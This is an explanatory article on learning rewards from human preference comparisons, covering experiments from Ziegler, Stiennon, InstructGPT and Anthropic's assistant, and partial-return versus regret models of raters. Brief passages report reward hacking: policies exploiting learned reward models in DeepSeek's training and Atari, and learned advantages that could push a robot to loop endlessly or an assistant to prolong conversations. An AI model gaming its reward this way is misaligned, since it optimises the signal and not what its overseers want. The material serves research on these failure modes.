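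When the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons per task, people preferred it to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each test used 1,024 excerpts and took the majority vote of three raters. The researchers also trained a model using rewards from a program that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so the human choices provided information that the off-the-shelf sentiment classifier did not.

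Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about as well as those trained on 5,000. Collecting comparisons throughout training didn't help either, though it had been essential in Pong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need very little data, since pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. However, the raters who judged the final models came from the same company as those who had supplied the training data. As the researchers point out, the results therefore show that the models learned to please those raters, but not that the raters' judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

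In the summarisation experiments, models trained with up to 60,000 comparisons mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers disagreed.

### A small model that beat a larger one

Stiennon and colleagues tried summarisation again with closer supervision of their raters and larger, GPT-3-style models. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. The policy first learned to imitate those summaries. Raters then compared summaries two at a time. Their comparisons were collected in large batches, and the published dataset contains 64,832 of them. Some pairs came from the current policy, while others included summaries by earlier models or the post's writer.

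The main test measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. They preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons 61% of the time, and summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. The smaller model had started by imitating the human-written summaries, which are hard to surpass by imitation alone.

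Length could have explained some of this, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To check, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the winner of each comparison based on which systems wrote the summaries and how much their lengths differed, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. The preference for the models trained on comparisons fell by about five percentage points, but their larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, would still have beaten the human-written summaries about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the advantage over imitation.

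The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

Without any training on news, the larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and it used about half as many words.

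These results are convincing evidence that the summaries were good, but weaker evidence that comparisons are the best use of a rater's time. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labour. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have people spend the same time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, so the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Imitation models trained on excellent summaries would have been a fairer test, and they might have closed part of the gap.

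### Instructions from real users

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything that users might type. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3. Training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
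3. The policy practised on about 31,000 prompts from users, with the reward model scoring each response.

InstructGPT was trained first on demonstrations and then on preferences, the same order that Ibarz and colleagues had used for Atari games. The prompts came mostly from people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story.

Ranking responses takes less reading than comparing them two at a time. A contractor who ranks nine responses reads nine and produces 36 comparisons, whereas making those comparisons separately would mean reading 72 responses. With at least six pairs per prompt, the rankings produced at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. It did better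 when they processed all the pairs from a prompt at once.

Since comparisons don't supply a zero for the reward, the researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' own responses averaged zero.

Raters preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Part of that improvement came from training on demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, and this figure is a better estimate of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added.

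Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, it made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But the unmodified method made the model worse on some standard language tests. The researchers largely fixed this by mixing in more of the original next-word training. The robot experiments had never needed this step because their policies began with no skills to lose.

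### A choice at every turn

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the method to whole conversations. Amodei and Brown, now at Anthropic, were again among the authors. At each turn, the model offered two replies, a rater picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The rater's choices therefore influenced which situations came up later, whereas in the 2017 experiments they affected the robot's behaviour only through training.

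People compared replies in two separate tasks. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The first task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the second about 44,000. The researchers relied mostly on the raters' own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful" rather than on detailed definitions. For the last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, raters talked to models that the researchers retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks.

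Collecting helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately exposed a conflict between the two goals. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, because refusing is often the safest reply and the least helpful one. Training on both kinds let a large model learn when to help and when to refuse politely. This was harder because raters in the harmlessness task picked the worse reply, which steered conversations towards bad behaviour and left few examples of handling a hostile user well. Bai and colleagues recommend that others have raters pick the better reply.

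Raters preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that the test contained no hostile users and may not represent real tasks. They trained the assistant without InstructGPT's first step, imitating human-written answers, which suggests that the step is useful but not essential. Training improved the largest models' results on most standard tests but worsened those of small models, so experiments on small models alone would have wrongly suggested that the method harms performance in general.

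Lambert and colleagues describe a shift from choosing among four options in 2019 to comparing pairs in 2020. Later projects didn't all compare pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses, while Anthropic's compared two. The number of options seems to have depended mostly on how much raters had to read before they could judge, and raters in a conversation had already read what came before the responses.

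### Checked answers and written rubrics

By 2025, comparisons were no longer central to some kinds of language model training. A program can check the model's answer to a problem with a known solution, or run tests on code the model writes, so people don't need to judge which of two attempts looks better.

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such checks to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Its researchers avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because a policy can learn to exploit them during long training. They still used reward models for general requests, where no program can check whether a reply is helpful. According to the version of their report published in *Nature* in September 2025, the final phase of training lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. More steps with those rewards risked reward hacking, the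 same failure that Ibarz and colleagues had seen in Atari games.

Written rubrics are useful for some tasks that fall between checkable answers and matters of taste. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a model judges how well a response meets them. For the optimistic goldfish poem, the criteria could be that the poem is short, mentions a goldfish and sounds hopeful. Two poems can meet all three criteria and still differ widely in quality, so developers often combine rubrics with comparisons. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, did this in its Kimi K2 model of July 2025. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model compared pairs of its own responses against a set of rubrics, and the results supplied the reward.

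## What is compared and what the choice is taken to measure

Whether the rater is a contractor or a model with a rubric, someone has to decide how much behaviour each question covers. It can be a second of movement, a whole answer, one line of a proof, or a robot's complete attempt at loading a dishwasher. That decision determines how much each judgment costs. It also affects what the judgment means, which is harder to settle.

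### How much to show

A comparison records little more than which option the rater preferred, so training has to divide the credit among everything the rater saw. When the preference model adds up rewards over a clip, each vote pushes up the reward for every step in the winning clip by the same amount. If a robot stumbles for 24 steps, recovers on the 25th, and wins the comparison, all 25 steps get equal credit until other clips show the stumble without the recovery.

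In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips only a second or two long, which limited the uncertainty about which movements each vote applied to. But the contractors lacked context, since the two clips usually began in different situations.

Comparing whole answers to one prompt removes that difficulty, and the rater can see how each answer ends. But the rater has to read both answers to the end, and the vote doesn't show which sentences led to the choice. An answer with nine sound paragraphs and one invented fact is judged as a whole.

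Some later work on text splits answers into single reasoning steps, so that each step can be credited separately. A step is quick to read, but the rater has to judge whether it helps reach a solution, which may mean solving the problem. Tokens are even smaller, and hardly anyone could say whether "therefore" was a better choice than "so". It makes more sense to compare whole answers and divide the credit among their tokens by formula.

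Robots present the same trade-off. A video of a whole episode shows whether the towel ended up folded, but it can last minutes, so one vote applies to thousands of actions. At the other extreme, raters could compare *action chunks*, the short runs of movements that many recent robot models output at once. Comparing two chunks that start from the same camera image would assign credit almost exactly to the movements that deserve it. But the rater would have to guess which small gripper movement will turn out better, and a physical robot can't easily return to the same instant to try the other one.

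### One answer, two descriptions

In text, the action can be either the entire reply or a single token. If it is the reply, the environment is the person who reads it and writes back, while if it is a token, the environment only appends it to the text.

Stiennon and colleagues precisely define the inner level, the one inside the reply. The episode ends when the policy outputs its end marker, and the discount factor is 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, a 40-token summary that scores 2 receives a reward of 0 for each of its first 39 tokens and 2 for the last.

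The inner level, where the program chooses individual tokens, is a computational convenience. A 24-token continuation from GPT-2's vocabulary can take about $10^{113}$ forms, too many to score, so the program builds the reply token by token. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes mixing the two levels as a common source of confusion, because choosing tokens involves no interaction with the person. Training usually counts nothing beyond the current reply, so the same chatbot can have a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$ within a reply and, in effect, $\gamma = 0$ between replies.

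### Partial return and regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters tend to pick the clip with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores where a clip starts and where it ends. In their example, one clip ends just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall. In the other, a car is about to crash when the clip begins, but it only scrapes the wall. Only the second clip includes a penalty for hitting something, so the partial return model favours the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would pick the second.

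To define regret, their alternative, let $V^*(s)$ be the return that a policy can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The difference is what that one action costs, and regret adds up these costs over the clip:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

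If chance plays no part, the intermediate terms cancel, and regret becomes $V^*(\text{start}) - [\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})]$.

For example, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. It starts five steps away, so $V^*(\text{start}) = -5$. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. The partial return is −2, the robot is now three steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip it takes two steps away from the goal. The partial return is again −2, but the goal is now seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each clip a probability of 0.5 when it compares partial returns, because they are equal. When it compares regrets, it gives the clip that approaches the goal a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98.

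A rater can judge summed reward just by watching what happens, but to judge regret they must be able to recognise the best available behaviour, or come close. That is plausible for a robot walking towards a door, but less so for a proof or a surgical procedure.

### What unlimited comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose raters followed one of these models exactly and compared every possible pair of clips without limit. Knox and colleagues ask whether a learner could then always find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If so, the preference model is *identifiable*.

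The regret model is provably identifiable. The best behaviour always has zero regret and any other behaviour has more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state. The partial return model is not identifiable in at least three situations.

Labels from raters who compare total reward can fail to identify the best policy if the raters never make mistakes. Suppose a policy can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win 11. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the policy should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the policy should decline. A rater who always picks the larger sum ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the labels are identical. Occasional errors would help because people confuse close sums more often than distant ones, so the error rate indicates how far apart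 the sums are. Labels from a rater who judges by regret distinguish the two cases even without errors. With a prize of 11, this rater prefers the gamble even when it loses, and with a prize of 9, prefers playing safe even to a win.

Knox and colleagues give a second counterexample that involves no chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot can leave a room directly through a window, with a penalty of 10, or walk two steps to a door. The door is better if the penalty for each step is 4, but the window is better if it is 6. In both cases, comparisons of one-step clips show only that the window is worse than any single step.

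Error-free labels are common in this field because much of the research uses scripts as raters, and scripts, unlike people, don't err. The 2018 Seaquest agent, which never properly learned how much more a rescued diver was worth than a shot enemy, learned from a script.

Partial return also fails when attempts can end at different times, because a constant added to every step's reward can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length. Regret avoids this problem, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes which actions have a regret of 0. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, learning with partial return failed badly with both human and synthetic labels until they added a workaround.

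When a clip is only one step long, the labels contain no information about the discount factor. Suppose reply A earns 5 now and nothing later, while reply B earns 3 now and 4 on the next turn. A is better by 5 to 3 if $\gamma = 0$, but B is better by 7 to 5 if $\gamma = 1$. A rater who looks only at the immediate reward picks A more often than B whatever the discount factor is, so the designer can't use the labels to choose it. Chatbot training typically uses one-step clips, with the whole reply as the step.

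### Fifty people and a delivery van

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, with small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks. Participants learned these values, expressed in dollars, by driving the van themselves. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 preferences remained.

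The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well each model fitted people's choices, with lower scores being better. Random guessing scores 0.69, the partial return model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. The regret model fitted better, but neither model came close to predicting individual choices.

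More direct evidence against partial return came from pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, whereas a rater who only added up rewards would have ignored the change in position.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from subsets of the preferences. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often, so its practical benefit was needing fewer labels. The test was generous to partial return in one respect, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies drove worse than random ones. On the other hand, the participants could see the whole map and had learned the exact rewards, and few people who judge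 robots or chatbots know as much.

### Mistaking the advantage for the reward

If people don't judge by summed reward, it's odd that training on this assumption has worked so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation. It rests on the *optimal advantage*,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. The regret model therefore also assigns a number to every step and adds the numbers up, exactly as the partial return model does. A program that fits a "reward" to choices based on regret will learn an approximation of the optimal advantage and call it a reward.

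In the example with the goal five steps away, the true reward is −1 for every step in any direction. The number that explains the raters' choices, the advantage, is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. The advantage is a better training signal because it immediately identifies the right step, whereas the robot can use the true reward to choose a step only after learning how long each route is. The researchers prove that training on the exact advantage leads to the same best policies as training on the reward, and that the discount factor no longer matters. In 100 small grid worlds, training was also faster with a learned advantage than with the true reward. The explanation fits the 2017 results in the racing game Enduro, where contractors rewarded progress towards overtaking well before the score did.

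But a network learns only an approximation, and comparisons don't determine the constant added to every output. Suppose every output is 1.2 too high. A step towards the goal now earns 1.2 and a step away earns −0.8, so the robot can gain 0.4 per round trip by stepping back and forth forever, without reaching the goal. The opposite error is harmful when the task has no natural end. If a patrolling robot loses a little on every lap, it will look for a way to end the attempt, such as falling down a staircase.

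This is *termination bias*. In tasks without chance or discounting, it depends on loops, which are routes that return to their starting state. If the learned rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, the best policy under those rewards avoids finishing. If the rewards around every loop add up to less than zero, that policy seeks to finish, whether or not it should.

The researchers tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated raters who followed regret. They compared policies that treated the learned advantage as a reward with policies that took the action with the highest advantage, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both were close to optimal. Adding clips that continue past the finish,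 where the reward is 0, reduced the error in the learned values but didn't eliminate it. The researchers couldn't tell in advance which way the loops would come out, so they advise designers to be wary.

They also apply the argument to chatbots. Training each reply as if nothing followed it is hard to justify in a conversation, where a good question now may lead to a much better answer later. The regret reading uses the same code but avoids this problem, because on that reading a rater who picks the better reply has already considered where it leads. The trained network then approximates the optimal advantage, and the right policy is to give the reply it scores highest.

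That makes the argument hard to test on existing systems, and the researchers ran no experiments on language models. The argument would matter if someone added up the learned rewards over a whole conversation. If those rewards are really advantages plus an unknown constant, the total could encourage the assistant to prolong conversations or cut them short for no good reason.

### When the two models agree

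Suppose that two clips start in the same state, chance plays no part, and both run to the end of the task. Nothing follows the end, so $V^*(\text{end}) = 0$, and each clip's regret is $V^*(\text{start})$ minus its partial return $R$. The starting value then cancels:

$$\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1 = (V^*(\text{start}) - R_2) - (V^*(\text{start}) - R_1) = R_1 - R_2.$$

The two models give the same probability. If the best possible answer would score 5 and two actual answers score 3 and 1, their regrets are 2 and 4. The scores and the regrets both differ by 2, so the better answer is chosen with probability 0.88 under either model.

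A single prompt with two finished answers meets all these conditions, because the answers share a starting point, a chosen token always appears as chosen, and nothing follows the answers. So for the summaries of 2020, it made no difference which model of the rater was right. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make the same point about single-step training of language models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They add that, to their knowledge, training on multi-turn interactions was not yet widespread.

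In a conversation, the conditions no longer hold. An assistant that asks "Which version of the software do you have?" has given no help yet, but it may be in a better position to help than one that guessed. The user's next message is also unpredictable. Raters can reasonably disagree if one considers only what the reply achieved and another considers how the conversation might continue.

Robot clips usually fail every condition under which partial return and regret agree, because they begin in different places, they stop in the middle of the task, and objects slip. Comparing whole episodes from the same starting arrangement fixes the first two problems, so an engineer who does this can ignore most of the dispute. The two measures still differ when objects slip. If two robots grasp a cup in the same way and one cup slides out because its handle is wet, partial return counts the fall against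 the robot, while regret doesn't.

### Judging an unfinished solution

The disagreement returns when a text answer is split into reasoning steps, because each step is an unfinished answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead.

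The same is true of automatic labels for steps. The Math-Shepherd system popularised the practice of having a model continue from a given step several times and labelling the step with the fraction of continuations that reach the correct final answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. That number is a forecast of success, much closer to $V^*$ than to a reward. Adding these labels as if they were rewards would count the same success repeatedly, so ten mediocre steps at 0.75 (total 7.5) would beat three excellent ones at 0.95 (total 2.85).

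Kim and colleagues built a training method on regret and compared it with several others, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method scores a step by combining DPO's score with a term for how well the trained policy predicts the rest of the solution as written. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 80.5% with the regret method and 77.3% with DPO. A token-level version of DPO reached 64.1%, barely above the untrained model's 61.7%. With 4 billion parameters, however, the token-level version did as well as the regret method.

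KTO, which learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs, was a stronger baseline. The regret method scored higher than KTO on some tests and lower on others. With the larger model, for instance, KTO scored 67.4% on the harder MATH problems and the regret method scored 65.5%.

These gains don't show that regret describes raters' choices better. The training pairs for mathematics were complete solutions, one correct and one incorrect, the labels for general requests were also synthetic, and nobody judged an unfinished step. Since the two preference models make the same predictions about finished answers to the same prompt, the improvement more likely comes from how the formula weights the later tokens.

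In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score with the smaller model from 72.6% to 77.7% and barely changed the regret method's score. They conclude that the regret method already treats an unfinished solution as worse, while DPO has to learn this from data. The evidence is a little weak, because plain DPO scored 77.3% in their main comparison without any shortened solutions.

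### Clips from skilled and clumsy robots

Knox and colleagues' formula also assumes that the robot acts optimally after every action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that the clips in a real dataset come from policies of very different quality. Picking up a full glass may be the right move for a skilled robot but lead to a spill if the robot is clumsy. Raters who expect each robot to carry on as it usually does will approve of the move only in the skilled robot's clip. A learner that doesn't know which robot made which clip will attribute the contradiction to chance. Text has almost none of this chance, because the response itself determines the next state.

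As a remedy, Cho and colleagues propose tagging each clip with the policy that produced it and measuring regret against what that policy would have achieved. They tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step clips. Some datasets mixed policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. A script labelled the clips by estimated regret.

Their method beat contrastive preference learning, which uses the optimal advantage and ignores the source of each clip, in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. One of the largest gaps was on picking objects from a bin, with mixed policies and one comparison per clip, where the success rates were 84% and 18%. Treating each clip as if it came from a policy that would always have acted exactly that way hurt performance little when the clips had one source, but a good deal when they had several.

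The result was much closer against a method that first learned an ordinary reward function. The new method won 14 of the 24 combinations and lost 10, including every version of opening a door. The script had labelled the clips by regret, so the reward-learning method relied on a wrong assumption about how the clips were labelled, yet it still often did better. This agrees with the 2023 argument that mistaking an advantage for a reward does less damage than one would expect.

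### Raters with mistaken beliefs

Treating choices as a measure of regret also means assuming that the rater understands the environment. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right but wrongly believes that the left edge of the map leads round to the right, as in some old video games. They will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that has the correct map and treats these choices as measuring regret can explain them only by placing a reward at the left edge.

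Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the rater's estimate $V(s_T)$ of the return after the last state. The learner fits both the rewards and $V$. Any mistaken belief the rater has about how the world works ends up in $V$, which the learner can discard. They prove that under fairly general conditions the remaining rewards match the rater's goals despite such mistakes. The table gives their conclusions for unlimited choices, with "yes" where the learned reward matches the rater's goals.

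| The rater chooses by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes optimal advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimal advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Separating the reward from $V$ could have helped in the 2018 Atari experiments, where raters favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball and the reward model learned to assign more reward to hits than to points. A hit makes later points more likely, so it belongs in $V$. In principle, a model that represented such expectations separately could have reserved the reward for scoring points.

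This takes a lot of data, however. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a 5-by-5 grid who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid's edges connect. Using clips of three steps, the program recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the rater's estimates of the future then cancel. All the raters were simulated, so it remains open how closely people follow the formula.

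The bootstrapped return also doesn't subtract the value of the starting state. When clips begin in different situations, a rater who judged by bootstrapped return would favor a robot for a lucky start, while a rater who judged by regret wouldn't.

### Teaching raters the formula

Researchers can try to influence people's choices to fit a formula, rather than look for a formula that fits their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in three ways on the delivery grid. Each time, they first taught participants the true rewards so that they could check the results.

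Showing groups of about 40 people each clip's regret or partial return clearly shifted their choices towards whichever measure they saw. This shows only that people can be influenced, since computing either measure requires already knowing the reward.

Training is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten to calculate either regret or partial return and use it to choose. Both groups' choices moved strongly towards the model they had learned. The reward functions learned from the regret group's choices improved, but those from the partial return group got worse. The researchers attribute this to the partial return model's identifiability problems, since choices that follow that model can lack information needed to recover the reward function.

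When participants trained on the delivery van and then judged a spaceship in a different grid world, the partial return training carried over but the regret training didn't. The regret group found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect that the arithmetic tired them. Regret training also had less room to help, because untrained participants already followed regret more closely than the group trained on partial return followed partial return.

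The easiest intervention was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices modestly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the effect could have been chance. In a version of the grid with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider where the van had ended up, luck included, but choices moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Wording evidently matters, but its effects are hard to predict. The 2017 instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" also sound like a question about outcomes, yet the contractors still gave credit for progress alone.

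Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it might be worth deliberately collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions. A person can judge winning the lottery to be better than losing it and still judge buying the ticket to be a mistake.

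## Whether the reward may depend on the past

Partial return and regret both add up one number per step. Under the Markov assumption, that number depends only on the current state and action. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the state contains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process as Markov if the current state and action contain everything in the history that would help predict the next state and reward.

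### Two mugs in the same picture

Suppose a robot has to bring someone a mug of water. In one attempt it carries the mug level, and in another it tips the mug and spills the water out of the camera's view. Both attempts end with an opaque mug on the table, and the two final frames are identical. A reward computed only from the final frame must therefore be the same for both attempts.

A Markovian reward can still penalize the spill when it happens, as long as the camera records it. If the robot loses 10 for spilling and gains 10 for putting the mug on the table, the two attempts total 10 and 0, which seems right. But after a spill, delivering the empty mug still earns 10, so the robot has no reason to go back to the tap. A Markovian reward can't make a later step worth less because of an earlier one unless the state shows the difference.

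A sensor that measured the water would solve this problem, but other tasks depend on the past in ways that are harder to sense. *EchoVLA* (2025) gives the example of a cabinet that looks much the same just before and after the robot opens it. A rater may also mark a robot down for spilling even if it mopped the floor and refilled the mug, leaving no trace. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) allow for both kinds of missing information, a fact about the world that the state leaves out and a change in the person watching.

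### Four frames for Atari, the whole text for a chatbot

The Markov assumption was reasonable in the 2017 robot experiments because the simulator supplied speeds as well as positions. A single Atari frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but a sequence of four does. Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model and the policy the same four frames, which cover about a quarter of a second. For tasks where observations hide more, they suggested a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

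A language model's state includes the whole text so far, so any score computed from the text is Markovian in that state. This holds even when a reward model marks down the last sentence of an answer for contradicting the first. The equivalent for a robot would be a state that included the full video of the attempt.

This works only while the text contains everything that matters. If a conversation is longer than the model can read at once, the program has to cut or summarise the early messages. A recipe with almonds may then get the same score whether or not the user mentioned a nut allergy at the start. The same thing happens if the user mentioned the allergy last month and the system kept no notes. Effects on the user are even harder to capture, because someone who understood an explanation and someone who gave up on it may both type "OK, thanks". These gaps matter little when a rater judges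 one reply to one prompt, but more if the goal is to help someone over weeks.

### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped the Markov assumption for robots. They also stopped treating every step in a clip as equally important, because people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, and it works as follows:

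1. The network reads the clip's states and actions in order. For each step $t$ it computes a reward $r_t$ from that step and the ones before it.
2. A further layer compares every step with every other step and gives each one a weight $w_t$. The weights add up to 1. Because they depend on the whole clip, a step can get a large weight because of something that happens later.
3. The weighted sum of the rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula:

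$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w_t^1 r_t^1}}{e^{\sum_t w_t^1 r_t^1}+e^{\sum_t w_t^2 r_t^2}}.$$

For example, a four-legged robot walks well for two steps and flips over on the third, with rewards of 3, 3 and −3. With equal weights the clip scores 1, and the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred to a clip that scores 0. If the flip has a weight of 0.8 and the other steps 0.1 each, the score is −1.8 and the chance falls to 14%.

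Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as before. After training, the program computes each step's reward from the last 100 steps and gives it to the policy without the weights. The policy therefore learns to increase an unweighted sum of rewards, although the network modeled people's choices with a weighted sum.

The researchers themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset, which took ten minutes or less in most cases. The policies then learned from fixed recordings of earlier behaviour, without making new attempts. The table shows average results over eight runs. For the first two groups of tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot arm, the numbers are success rates in per cent.

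| Task | Markovian reward | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| One- and two-legged robots moving forwards | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The gains are large in the first two rows, but it isn't clear that they come from using the history. The recurrent network also uses it, and in the maze it did little better than the Markovian reward. Preference Transformer also scored higher in the maze, by 50 to 26, when a script supplied the labels by adding up per-step task rewards. A reward that ignores the history can explain those labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helped the network learn a reward that was easier to train on.

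The Hopper's double backflip is a clearer case for letting the reward depend on the past, because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned. Using Preference Transformer, the Hopper learned the move from 300 comparisons, but it failed to learn it with a Markovian reward.

### A stronger Markovian baseline

Much of the improvement in the second row came from a single Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 12 to 85. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained their own Markovian reward on the same human labels and reached 70 on that dataset, though the results varied widely between runs. They credit careful tuning and a trick that creates extra training examples by cutting shorter pieces out of the clips. Their results average 88 for the moving robots and 80 for the arm, both higher than Preference Transformer's published results. The trick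 doesn't suit a reward that depends on earlier steps, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

They didn't test the maze, where the gap had been widest. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) did, with labels from crowd workers who had no background in robotics. On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues had also used, and with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, a Markovian reward averaged 52 and a transformer modelled on their design averaged 51. The transformer's score was about the same as in the original study, but the Markovian reward's was much higher than it had been there. With a different algorithm, the transformer averaged 50 and the Markovian reward 37 across all six mazes tested. The researchers prefer the transformer overall because its results were more stable and better on average.

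*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies trained on Preference Transformer's rewards did worse than those trained on Markovian ones, and that their scores fluctuated more during training. To find out why, the researchers plotted the rewards for a Hopper attempt that lasted 712 steps. The Markovian reward followed the jumps and landings, but the transformer's reward barely responded to them and, for the first 600 steps, repeated a pattern every 200 steps. The training clips were 200 steps long, and the researchers suspect that the network couldn't handle anything longer. Cutting a long attempt into 200-step pieces avoids that problem but makes the reward start afresh at every cut. Kim and colleagues' moving window of recent steps has no such cuts, so the worse results may come partly from how the researchers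 applied the network.

The case for a history-dependent reward is therefore weak on these benchmarks. That isn't surprising, since the simulated states already include positions and speeds, so past states add little information. A robot that works from camera images has more to gain from such a reward.

### When the reward model knows more than the policy

A reward model that takes the history as input can cause a new problem when it is used to train a policy that is given only the current state. Kim and colleagues used this combination, which Hejna and Sadigh call "theoretically inconsistent".

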